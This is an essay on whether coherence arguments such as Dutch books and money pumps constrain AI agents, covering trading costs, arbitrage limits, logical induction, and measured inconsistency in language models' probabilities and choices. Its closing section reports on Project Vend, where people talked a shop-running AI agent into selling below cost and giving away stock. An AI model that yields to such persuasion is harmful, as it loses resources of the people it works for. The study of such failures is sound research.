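Agents that are undecided about probabilities face the same pressure. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing how to choose*, ask whether decision rules for such agents would recommend themselves. One of these rules, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one of the agent's probability distributions. Suppose the agent has exact probabilities for a wide range of decisions it might face, and uses E-admissibility to choose a policy for all of them in advance. The rule then permits only policies that almost always match the choices of an expected utility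 maximiser with one fixed distribution.

For example, suppose the agent that buys rain tickets at 0.30 and sells them at 0.50 is equally likely to receive one of two offers: someone will sell it a ticket for 0.35, or someone will pay it 0.45 to issue one. Inertia tells it to refuse both. If it accepted whichever offer came, its expected gain would be

½ · (p − 0.35) + ½ · (0.45 − p) = 0.05,

where p is the probability of rain. The gain doesn't depend on p. So the agent would do better on average by acting as if it had a single price of, say, 0.40, even though it has no reason to think that rain has a 40% chance.

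The calculation assumes that the offers carry no information about the weather. If they come from better-informed traders, the agent could lose on both, and inertia would prevent those losses. Trading costs also reduce what the agent gives up through inertia. If each trade costs the agent 0.05, accepting either offer gains it nothing on average. When trading costs are high enough, an agent can leave its preferences incomplete without being exploited or missing much.

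## Who would exploit an agent, and at what cost to themselves

So far, the main expense we have considered for an exploiter is the cost of each trade. A real exploiter would also have to find the inconsistency and have enough money to hold their positions until those positions pay out. Either of these further expenses can protect an agent whose prices allow a sure gain in theory.

### Money and patience

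In textbooks, arbitrage takes no capital and carries no risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argue that hardly any real arbitrage is like this. Suppose a contract for the future delivery of German government bonds trades at 240,000 marks in London, and an identical one trades at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will gain 5,000 marks by the delivery date. But the exchanges require deposits of 6,500 marks, and they collect losses as prices move. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before then, the trader must pay in another 5,000. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss.

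Most professional arbitrageurs trade with other people's money, and their investors don't understand the strategy well enough to judge it. When the two prices move further apart, the investors see only a loss. They may decide that the trader is incompetent and withdraw their money, just when the trade has become more profitable. Shleifer and Vishny call this performance-based arbitrage.

Shleifer and Vishny model an asset that will certainly be worth 1 at the last of three dates. At the first date, pessimistic traders alone would hold its price down to 0.70. Arbitrageurs have 0.20 to spend, and if they spend it all, the price is 0.90 and they own 22.2% of the asset. At the second date the pessimism may vanish. If it deepens instead, the price is 0.60 plus whatever the arbitrageurs have left. The last row of the table is Shleifer and Vishny's own example, and the other rows follow from the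 same equations.

| Investors' response to the loss | Arbitrageurs' funds | Price | Share of the asset they own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the lost money | 0.200 | 0.800 | 25.0% |
| Neither add nor withdraw money | 0.171 | 0.771 | 22.2% |
| Withdraw a further 20% of the loss | 0.164 | 0.764 | 21.4% |

In the last case the arbitrageurs sell part of their holding at 0.764, although they know the asset will be worth 1 at the next date. If the chance that the pessimism deepens is above 35%, fear of such a sale makes them keep some money in reserve at the first date, and the initial price is below 0.90.

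Shleifer and Vishny concede that some funds restrict withdrawals and that some traders have their own money. They expect the effect to matter most in extreme conditions, when most people who understand a market have already committed their capital.

How far this protects an AI agent depends on when the exploiter gets paid. In a money pump the agent pays at each swap, so the exploiter needs little more than a stock of goods. A Dutch book pays only when the bets settle. Suppose an agent sells a ticket on each possible winner of an election a year away, for 0.98 in total, and the winning ticket pays 1. Someone who buys them all gains 0.02 for certain, but would earn more by putting the money in a bank that pays 4%. The tickets would beat the bank only if they sold for less than about 0.96 in total. If the exploiter buys from the agent and sells the same tickets on an exchange that requires deposits,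 they also face the same risk as the bond trader.

### Finding the inconsistency

Suppose a host will seat four guests at three tables. For each of the six pairs of guests, an agent is certain that the two will sit apart, so it will pay 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if they do. At least two guests must share a table, so a trader can sell the agent all six tickets for 6 and pay out at most 5. But any five of the claims can be true together, so a trader who examines only five of the prices will find no guaranteed profit.

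With hundreds of guests and a long list of pairs, the agent's prices are coherent only if some seating keeps every listed pair apart. Deciding whether such a seating exists is NP-complete, which means that a proposed seating is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Exploiting the agent is harder in one respect than showing that its prices are coherent, which takes only one suitable seating. To be sure of a profit, the trader must know that no seating works, and there is no known short way to prove this in general.

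Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, ranks traders by k, the largest number of logically linked bets they can combine. With k = 2, a trader can compare a claim with its negation, or with the same claim in other words. With k = 3, a trader can also check whether "A is taller than C" is priced consistently with "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C". Dragonevskiy's ladder theorem has three parts:

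- The best sure gain for a trader with limit k equals the largest inconsistency within any group of prices that the trader can combine.
- This gain never falls as k rises, and it reaches its full value when k covers every claim.
- For a fixed k, the time needed to check all the groups is polynomial in the number of claims. Without a limit on k, checking for coherence is NP-complete.

A polynomial-time search can still take a long time. Among 1,000 claims there are about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and more than a quadrillion groups of six, although a trader can skip groups of unrelated claims. If no likely exploiter can check groups of more than k claims, the threat of exploitation forces the agent to be consistent only within groups of that size.

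Inconsistencies that appear only in large groups of prices also earn a trader little per ticket. The trader in the seating example gains 1 on six tickets, or about 0.17 per ticket. More generally, if an agent's prices for n events are inconsistent but any n − 1 of them are consistent, the best sure gain is at most 1/n per ticket. For each event, some probability distribution fits the other n − 1 prices exactly. In the average of these n distributions, each event's probability differs from its price by at most 1/n, because n − 1 of the distributions match that price and the other is off by at most 1. By Andrews and Sarkar's theorem, the sure gain per ticket can be no larger than this. A half-spread of 0.05 therefore prevents anyone from profiting from such an inconsistency if it involves 20 or more events.

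A trader who chooses the questions can avoid the search. The trader can easily multiply two large primes and offer bets on the factors of the product. Only one answer is possible, so an agent that sells tickets on the true answer for less than 1 takes a sure loss, even if finding that answer would take it years. The agent can protect itself by quoting a very wide spread on such questions or by declining to bet.

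### Logical induction

De Finetti's standard, applied to mathematics, would require an agent to be certain of every theorem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that a computer can meet. Each day, a reasoner posts prices for mathematical sentences, while a slow process publishes more and more theorems. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices, and the time they take to compute each day's strategy may grow only polynomially with the number of days.

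Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means the trader risks a finite amount and can gain without limit. A reasoner that no such trader exploits is a *logical inductor*.

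Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible losses grow until the theorem appears in print. After that, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains $0.50 a day forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist. Traders must respond continuously to prices, so a trader who would buy at one price and sell at another would do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and posts prices that leave this combined trader with almost nothing to gain.

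A logical inductor's prices become coherent probabilities in the limit. It also learns to assign high probabilities to theorems before anyone has proved them, if an efficient program can list them. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular distant digit being a 7.

However, the standard barely constrains a reasoner's prices on any particular day. A trader who wins a million dollars and then can win no more has not exploited the reasoner, so a reasoner could post absurd prices for the first thousand days and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to converge.

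The traders in this theory have limited computing time, but they can hold a losing position for any number of years. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, investors would withdraw their money from a trader who did this. The traders also pay no trading fees. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.99. Without fees, a trader can gain a cent a day forever. With a fee of two cents per share, nobody can profit, and the threat of exploitation no longer pushes the price up to $1.

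### Pressure without an exploiter

An agent can also lose from its inconsistency when nobody is trying to exploit it. Grace describes an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that limits the user to evenings. The user pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. Each offer was ordinary, and no one needed to know the assistant's preferences to cause the loss.

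An observer could always invent a goal that fits this behaviour, such as a liking for that exact series of purchases, and some writers conclude from this that coherence arguments predict nothing. Grace replies that what matters is what the assistant actually wants. If it wants a good membership and wants to save money, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to make agents pursue their goals more forcefully, because they waste less effort working against themselves.

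Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that humans still make inconsistent choices in well-known experiments, after hundreds of thousands of years in which consistency would have helped them. But computers have done in decades things that took evolution far longer, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI. Grace's page for the research group AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the realistic chance of a loss must be large enough to make this a priority, and the agent must respond by becoming consistent rather than by deciding that it likes losing money. The page concludes that the pressure may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

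Training for accuracy puts more direct pressure on beliefs. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and what happens, so a lower score is better. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues to show that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves the score in every possible outcome. For example, a person who gives heads a probability of 0.60 and tails 0.70 would score better with 0.45 and 0.55, whichever way the coin lands.

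| Probabilities of heads and tails | Score if heads | Score if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.650 | 0.450 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The correction improves the score by 0.045 either way. No trader is involved, so trading costs don't weaken this reason for coherence. But someone has to find the inconsistency before the agent can correct it, and the gain may be small. The result also applies only to probabilities, so it gives an agent no reason to make its preferences complete or transitive.

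#### Adaptation to a market

Nau and McCardle's *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (1991) treats rationality as a property of markets first and of individuals second. In its account, traders inherit informal rules of thumb and pass them on, in a process like natural selection. Arbitrageurs take money from traders whose rules are inconsistent. The rest come to look as if they maximise expected utility, though they may never calculate it.

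If arbitrage makes agents consistent, they should be most consistent where there is most arbitrage. An AI system that trades shares all day might learn to price them consistently, but that would be poor evidence that it ranks research projects consistently, since no one makes a living by arbitraging those rankings. Nau and McCardle also allow separate buying and selling prices, so even an agent that has adapted to heavy arbitrage may have no single probability for each event.

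#### What consistency costs

Bales argues that becoming fully immune to exploitation has drawbacks that probably outweigh its benefits. One drawback is the computation required, since maximising expected utility is intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail. A coarser description makes the problem manageable but ignores distinctions that might matter.

Developers who work on making an agent more consistent give up the chance to improve it in other ways. Fraudsters and people who know more about the stock market can take money even from a perfectly consistent agent. Developers might therefore protect an agent better by teaching it about finance than by removing the last inconsistencies from its preferences.

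An inconsistent agent may also object to a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its replacement. A replacement with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the replacement prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original agent prefers C, so it would see the replacement as paying for a worse outcome.

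Bales also offers company boards as evidence that inconsistency can survive competition. If three directors rank three plans differently, majority votes can favour the first plan over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Boards still decide by majority vote, so either few people exploit these cycles or voting has benefits that outweigh the losses.

An agent's loss depends on how often it meets someone who can exploit it. Suppose it makes a million trades a year, and one in ten thousand is with a person who has found a way to gain five cents from it. It loses $5 a year, which is too little to justify paying an engineer to look at the problem. But if that person can repeat the trade a million times, the loss is $50,000. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove its vulnerabilities if doing so was not too expensive, so it might fix this one in the second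 case but not in the first.

### Contradictory opinions

The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1972 course handout *Why conditionalize?* defends the standard rule for updating probabilities, thought that an agent open to a Dutch book has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. For him, Dutch book arguments were about this contradiction, which is irrational whether or not it puts the agent at risk of losing money. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes his remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that anyone who saw one coming could refuse to do business.

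Trading costs don't affect this argument. Someone who values a ticket on heads at $0.60 and one on tails at $0.70 values the pair at $1.30 if they add the two values, but they also know that the pair pays exactly $1. If a fee of $0.20 per ticket makes the Dutch book unprofitable, they still value the same pair at both $1.30 and $1.

But Lewis's argument concerns an agent's opinions, which may differ from the prices it quotes. An agent can quote a spread to cover its fees, or because it has no exact opinion, without holding contradictory opinions.

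In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani makes the comparison with logic more exact. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if they can't all be true under any interpretation of their words. Mahtani calls an agent incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money overall under every interpretation of the claims involved. For example, bets on "heads" and "not heads" at the wrong prices together lose money whatever "heads" means. On this definition, the Dutch book arguments for the rules of probability succeed, but the one for Reflection, a principle that ties an agent's present beliefs to its expected future beliefs, fails.

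The same approach is less secure for preferences. In 2013, Gustafsson proposed a version of the money pump that needs no exploiter. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must choose one of the three, and whichever it picks, it prefers another. Levy objects that preferences between pairs needn't settle a choice among three. He uses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home. Maurice has the last preference because staying home would seem cowardly if he could go mountaineering instead. Offered all three, he may happily choose Rome, since that would seem cultured and not cowardly.

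Even where Lewis is right about what rationality requires, we can't predict that AI systems will meet the requirement unless some process makes them do so. Training for accuracy could do this for probabilities, but it wouldn't necessarily remove contradictions that the training data never test.

### Where the costs are heading

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets, such as those of finding prices and negotiating contracts, shape how people organise an economy. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could dramatically reduce these costs. An agent can compare thousands of offers and negotiate many deals at once, because the work takes only computing power. ARIA, a British government research agency, also writes that AI is "collapsing" these costs.

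Shahidi and colleagues also expect new frictions. When AI lets people write job applications with almost no effort, employers receive too many to read. Platforms may respond by charging for each post, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents each time they collect a page. Firms may also make their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them.

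Shahidi and colleagues don't discuss coherence, but the results on trading costs suggest what each change would do.

| Change | Effect on an exploiter | Consequence for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper search | Can check larger groups of prices | Needs to be consistent within larger groups |
| Cheaper negotiation and contracts | Pays less for each trade | Loses money through smaller inconsistencies |
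| Charges per post or page | Pays a fixed fee | Is still open to sure gains if it accepts large orders |
| Congestion | Waits between trades, while prices may move | Is safer from schemes that need several trades |
| Obfuscation | Has trouble learning the agent's prices | Is harder to exploit if its own prices are obscure, but wastes more if other sellers' are |

At a trading cost of 0.05 per ticket, an inconsistency that disappears when any one price is left out can be profitable only if it involves at most 19 events. At 0.01, the limit rises to 99. But a trader who can't search groups that large gains nothing from the lower cost, so the difficulty of search would be the agent's main protection. That protection may weaken too. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a small neural network learned to pick out profitable bets without being told which they were.

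AI could also make investors more patient. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, investors withdraw money after losses because they can't tell a bad trader from an unlucky one. If they knew the trader was competent, a wider price gap would only raise the return they expected. Investors whose own agents could verify a trading strategy would have less reason to withdraw, so exploiters could hold positions longer.

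Cheaper trading also helps the agent, because the agent can compare more offers before accepting one. But it also means that an undecided agent gives up more by refusing trades.

Shahidi and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as markets rely more on agents. The incentive is stronger when many agents run on the same model, because they are likely to share many of its inconsistencies. An exploiter could pay once to find a flaw and then use it against all of them. If a million people used such agents, a $100,000 search would break even at a gain of ten cents per agent.

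## Exploitable inconsistency measured in language models

Several groups have measured inconsistency in language models by asking a model related questions and calculating how much a trader could win from its answers. Nearly all of these traders are hypothetical, but their gains show how high trading costs would have to be to make exploiting the model unprofitable. In trials where an agent ran a shop for real customers, it lost money for reasons other than inconsistency.

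### From broken rules to guaranteed profits

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probabilities often broke the rules of probability, in ways that resembled human errors. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured such failures as the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a group of related forecasts. They asked for each forecast separately and tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on ten rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.

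Their trader deals with a logarithmic market maker, which changes its price as people trade. Someone who moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the claim turns out to be true. If a model gives an event probability p and its negation probability q, the best guaranteed profit is

−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

For probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, which should total 1, the logarithmic measure is about 0.010, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. A trader who could sell tickets at those two prices would gain 0.05 per ticket, so the two figures aren't comparable. They can also rank inconsistencies differently. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10 and allow the same gain per ticket, but the logarithmic measure rises to about 0.057 because it gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

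Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. They then built a forecaster that generates related questions and adjusts its answers to remove the arbitrage between them. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. This is compatible with the theorem that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always improves the Brier score, because the theorem concerns the total score for a group of questions. The forecast for any one question can get worse while the total improves.

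### Forecasts of share returns

Andrews and Sarkar measured the largest sure gain per ticket, which is also the half-spread that would remove it. They gave each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users, then used a linear program to find the best set of bets against the answers. They did this for 15 models and 100 combinations of a share and a date.

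In one especially inconsistent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one happening. A trader who used these probabilities as prices, buying a ticket on each of the first two events and selling one on the third, would gain 0.0334 for certain, or about 0.011 per ticket.

The average gain ranged from 0.002 per ticket for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For comparison, a trader could gain 0.20 per ticket from a model that gave an event and its opposite a probability of 0.70 each. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell between these two. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in how much a trader could gain, but only 32 differed clearly in accuracy.

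Andrews and Sarkar ran further tests on GPT-OSS-120B alone. Adding questions that linked two shares, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the gain by 0.0024, slightly more than the whole gain in the basic test. Extra questions can never lower the best gain, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared question sets of equal size. The sets with tighter logical links still allowed a larger gain, by 0.0010 per ticket for two shares and 0.0021 for two days.

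Asking the model about all 14 events in a single query almost eliminated the inconsistency. Averaging five answers to each question helped much less, because the model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. A trader who found an inconsistency could therefore expect it to recur when the model was asked again.

Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the gain, but adding a news headline about the company increased it. Irrelevant remarks, such as the person asking mentioning that they had coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%, also increased it, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism about the share and another giving a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

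The method works even when nobody will know the outcome for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found average gains of 0.007 to 0.008 per ticket.

Nobody could have collected these gains. Andrews and Sarkar point out that the models' forecasts were not tradable and that the "profits" only measure inconsistency.

### Comparison with real trading costs

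Prediction markets sell the kind of ticket these calculations assume. In *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) measured spreads on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, over 171 days from February to August 2026. The archive used holds about 81% of the markets listed in that time. The median spread was 3.8 cents, so the half-spread was 1.9 cents. A quarter of the daily figures were 1 cent or less, and a quarter were 26 cents or more.

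These figures give a barely traded market the same weight as a busy one. In a sample that excluded markets with fewer than 100 trades, *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found that the half-spread on tickets priced near 50 cents was about 2% of the price, or one cent.

Fees add to the cost. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, charges 0.07 · p(1 − p) dollars, rounded up, for a ticket with price p. The fee is at most 1.75 cents before rounding. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) applies this formula to past trades and finds an average fee of 1.2 to 1.3 cents. The more recent *Public Opinion as an Option* (2026) uses the same formula. Polymarket's fees vary by subject, and it charges none on geopolitics markets.

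The table shows what each cost would leave of the smallest and largest average gains that Andrews and Sarkar found.

| Trading cost | Cost per $1 ticket | Left of a gain of 0.002 | Left of a gain of 0.199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket half-spread, lower quartile | 0.005 | Nothing | 0.194 |
| Average Kalshi fee | about 0.0125 | Nothing | about 0.187 |
| Polymarket half-spread, median | 0.019 | Nothing | 0.180 |
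| Polymarket half-spread, upper quartile | 0.130 | Nothing | 0.069 |

An agent that quoted GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities with a typical Polymarket spread would usually be safe from a sure loss on these 14 events. At the narrowest spreads it would sometimes be exposed, because the gain was at least 0.005 on 15 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. An agent that quoted Mistral Small 3.2's probabilities would need a half-spread of about 0.20. If it put the chance of an event at 50%, it would have to buy tickets at 0.30 and sell them at 0.70, and few people would want to trade at those prices.

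Fees would also have made the especially inconsistent case unprofitable to exploit. At Kalshi's rates, the trader's three tickets would cost about 0.044 in fees, more than the 0.033 the trades earn. Real traders face the same difficulty. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test of automated trading strategies on Polymarket, notes that many strategies aim at mispricings about as small as the fee, and that traders may not get the displayed price for the quantity they want.

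Polymarket removes one obstacle to exploitation, the inability to sell short. Anyone can exchange $1 for a pair of tickets, one on each side of a question. If an agent would pay $0.70 for each ticket, a trader could create a pair for $1 and sell both to the agent for $1.40.

The irrelevant remarks matter more when trading has costs. A tenfold increase would raise GPT-OSS-120B's average gain from 0.002 to about 0.02, roughly the median half-spread on Polymarket. A spread that protects an agent in ordinary conversation might then be too small to protect it from an exploiter who chooses what to say to it.

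### The same claim in two formats

A model may also assign different probabilities to the same claim when its wording changes. Dragonevskiy tested four small models on claims about real places, real people and invented objects. The test posed these claims in different formats, including yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. Dragonevskiy measured each model's probability for a claim as the probability that its answer would begin with an affirmative word.

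Within a single format, the models looked nearly coherent. Dragonevskiy had decided before the experiment that the project would not be worth continuing if the median gain was below 0.05, and it was below 0.05 for all four models. Dragonevskiy then looked at bets made by buying a ticket in one format and selling a ticket on the same claim in the other.

| Model | Median gain per ticket within a format | Average gain per ticket across formats | Claims with a cross-format gain above 0.25 |
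|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The two columns of gains aren't strictly comparable, because a few very large gains can raise an average much more than a median. Dragonevskiy also chose the second measure after seeing the first results. Even so, the cross-format gains are large. A gain of 0.151 on each of two tickets means the model's prices for the same claim differed by about 0.30. All four averages exceed Polymarket's median half-spread, though the 3B model's barely does.

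The 7B model's inconsistencies were concentrated in a few subjects. The median gain from bets on negations and rewordings was zero for capital cities and people's ages, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. Gains so close to the maximum of 0.50 per ticket mean that the model was giving confident answers that contradicted each other.

Dragonevskiy proves that training a model to predict text can produce this kind of inconsistency. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and write formally 70% of the time, while the other half deny it and write formally 30% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.70 after a formal question and 0.30 after an informal one, but the style of a user's question is no evidence about the answer. A trader can buy at 0.30, sell at 0.70 and gain 0.40 on the pair.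 More data of the same kind won't help, because the model already predicts the text correctly. The theorem may not explain the gaps in the table, and Dragonevskiy notes that finding a pattern that fits a theorem does not test it.

#### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5B model with a penalty equal to the profit of the best trader limited to two tickets. In the first experiment, the median gain from bets on a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the four training runs collapsed, producing models that a trader can't exploit but that are no use for answering questions. In one form of collapse, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.50, and in the other it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the truth.

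The second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the gain from negations fell to 0.0015 and the average gain across formats fell to 0.041, compared with 0.116 for models trained only to answer factual questions. The models trained against the trader were also slightly more accurate, at 85% against 83%. Two of the ten runs missed Dragonevskiy's stability standard. With the accuracy penalty but no trader, the gain across formats stayed at 0.137, so the trader was responsible for reducing it. The remaining gain of 0.041 is still about twice Polymarket's median half-spread.

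The method was less stable on the 7B model, where one of four runs collapsed. None collapsed in a later trial of four runs with different settings.

Some of the 7B model's apparent coherence within a format reflects overconfidence. Before any of this training, the model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most claims. A model that assigns probability 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation satisfies the rules of probability even if the claim is false.

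### Choices between investments

The measurements so far concern probabilities, but money pumps exploit preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

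Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity on sets of three investments where a model's first two choices implied a ranking, checking whether its third choice agreed. Eleven models passed at least 95.7% of the time, and four of them always did. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7% of the time, so its choices formed a cycle in about one set in seven. When one investment had a higher return and a lower risk than another, every model ranked it higher.

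These scores combine the results from both orders of the options to correct for position bias, which was strong in most of the models. When the two investments were identical, nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means choosing each with equal probability. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the model ends up with the same investment either way.

An agent that tends to pick the first of two nearly equal investments might be exploitable. A trader could list a slightly worse investment first, and the agent might give up its own for it. The trader could then repeat this with one that is slightly worse again. The transitivity scores can't rule out this scheme, because the effect of order is removed before testing for cycles.

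Adding an irrelevant third option, an investment with worse return and risk than both of the others, also changed the models' odds of choosing one of those two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, the scores ran from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't, and that the instability shows only when a model is close to indifferent. A seller could use such an option as a decoy to tip a close decision.

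None of these choices involved a payment, so the results don't show how much a trader could charge for each swap, or what trading cost would prevent a money pump. If the cycles and order effects appear only when a model is almost indifferent, a small cost might prevent one.

All 12 models were averse to risk, some almost four times as much as others. Risk aversion isn't an inconsistency, but it could make the price a model would pay for a ticket lower than the probability it gives to the event.

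### Stated probabilities and actual bets

A trader profits from the prices at which an agent trades, which may differ from the probabilities the agent states. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared seven models' stated probabilities with their bets. They asked the models for the probabilities of future events, using open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then told them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet.

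A model that puts an event at 60% when the market puts it at 50% should bet on the event. No model bet in line with its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs in a majority of cases. The models could mostly bet correctly on simple problems such as a fair coin toss. Their bets stayed much the same when the researchers changed the goal the models had to maximise. This suggests that something fairly stable other than the stated probability determined the bets.

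If an agent's bets don't match its stated probabilities, a Dutch book calculated from those probabilities could fail against the agent's actual prices, and coherent answers wouldn't prove that the agent was safe from exploitation. A bet against the agent's own stated probability is bad by its own standards, but it might still win, so it doesn't by itself give anyone a sure gain.

Pal and colleagues also tested how models respond to new evidence. They gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, and then revealed the rest. The new probabilities differed by up to 30% on average from those that the standard updating rule implied, given the models' other answers. Most models' probabilities became less accurate after the extra evidence.

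The newest models in that study were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found much closer agreement in stronger models. They built on a test from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, of whether a model's stated probability could be the belief behind its decision. If it is, the true outcome should not help predict the decision once the stated probability is known. If the outcome does help, the model acted on information that its stated probability left out.

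Smolin and Wilder gave nine models cases from kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and others about what to do. They tried to explain all of a model's answers to a case with a single number, its inferred degree of belief. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one kind of answer ranked cases correctly for the other kind about 80% to 95% of the time. The model's stated probability accounted for more than 90% of this predictive power for the best models. Weaker models did much worse.

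Models were also given the same decision in different forms. A model might be told that it should act if the probability is above one third, that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can make a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. All three imply the same cut-off of one third. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet. The difference largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Reluctance to bet works like a lower buying price and could protect an agent from exploitation, so it isn't necessarily a weakness.

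These results are compatible with the Dutch books that Andrews and Sarkar found. A model that exaggerated every probability by the same formula would be easy to predict, but its probabilities for related events wouldn't add up. Smolin and Wilder didn't ask about sets of events whose probabilities have to add up.

In one experiment, two models each reasoned several times about the same case and gave a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If an agent runs as many copies, two of them could therefore start with the same facts and arrive at different prices, and a trader could buy from the copy with the lower price and sell to the one with the higher price. How often this happens probably depends on the model and the task, since GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its share forecasts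 exactly.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

Anthropic has tested an agent against people who were free to take advantage of it. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the safety company Andon Labs. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the shop lost money over time, and mischievous employees goaded the agent into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

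A later version ran a shop for journalists. According to a Wall Street Journal reporter's account, carried by To Vima, the agent had given away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that the journalists had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes".

These losses came from persuasion and bad pricing. Someone who buys a cube for less than the shop paid profits from a single trade, even if the agent's preferences have no cycles and its probabilities add up. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences would lose money the same way if it cared more about pleasing customers than about profit, or if it believed everything they told it. A spread would not have helped much, because the customers changed the price the agent would have based it on.

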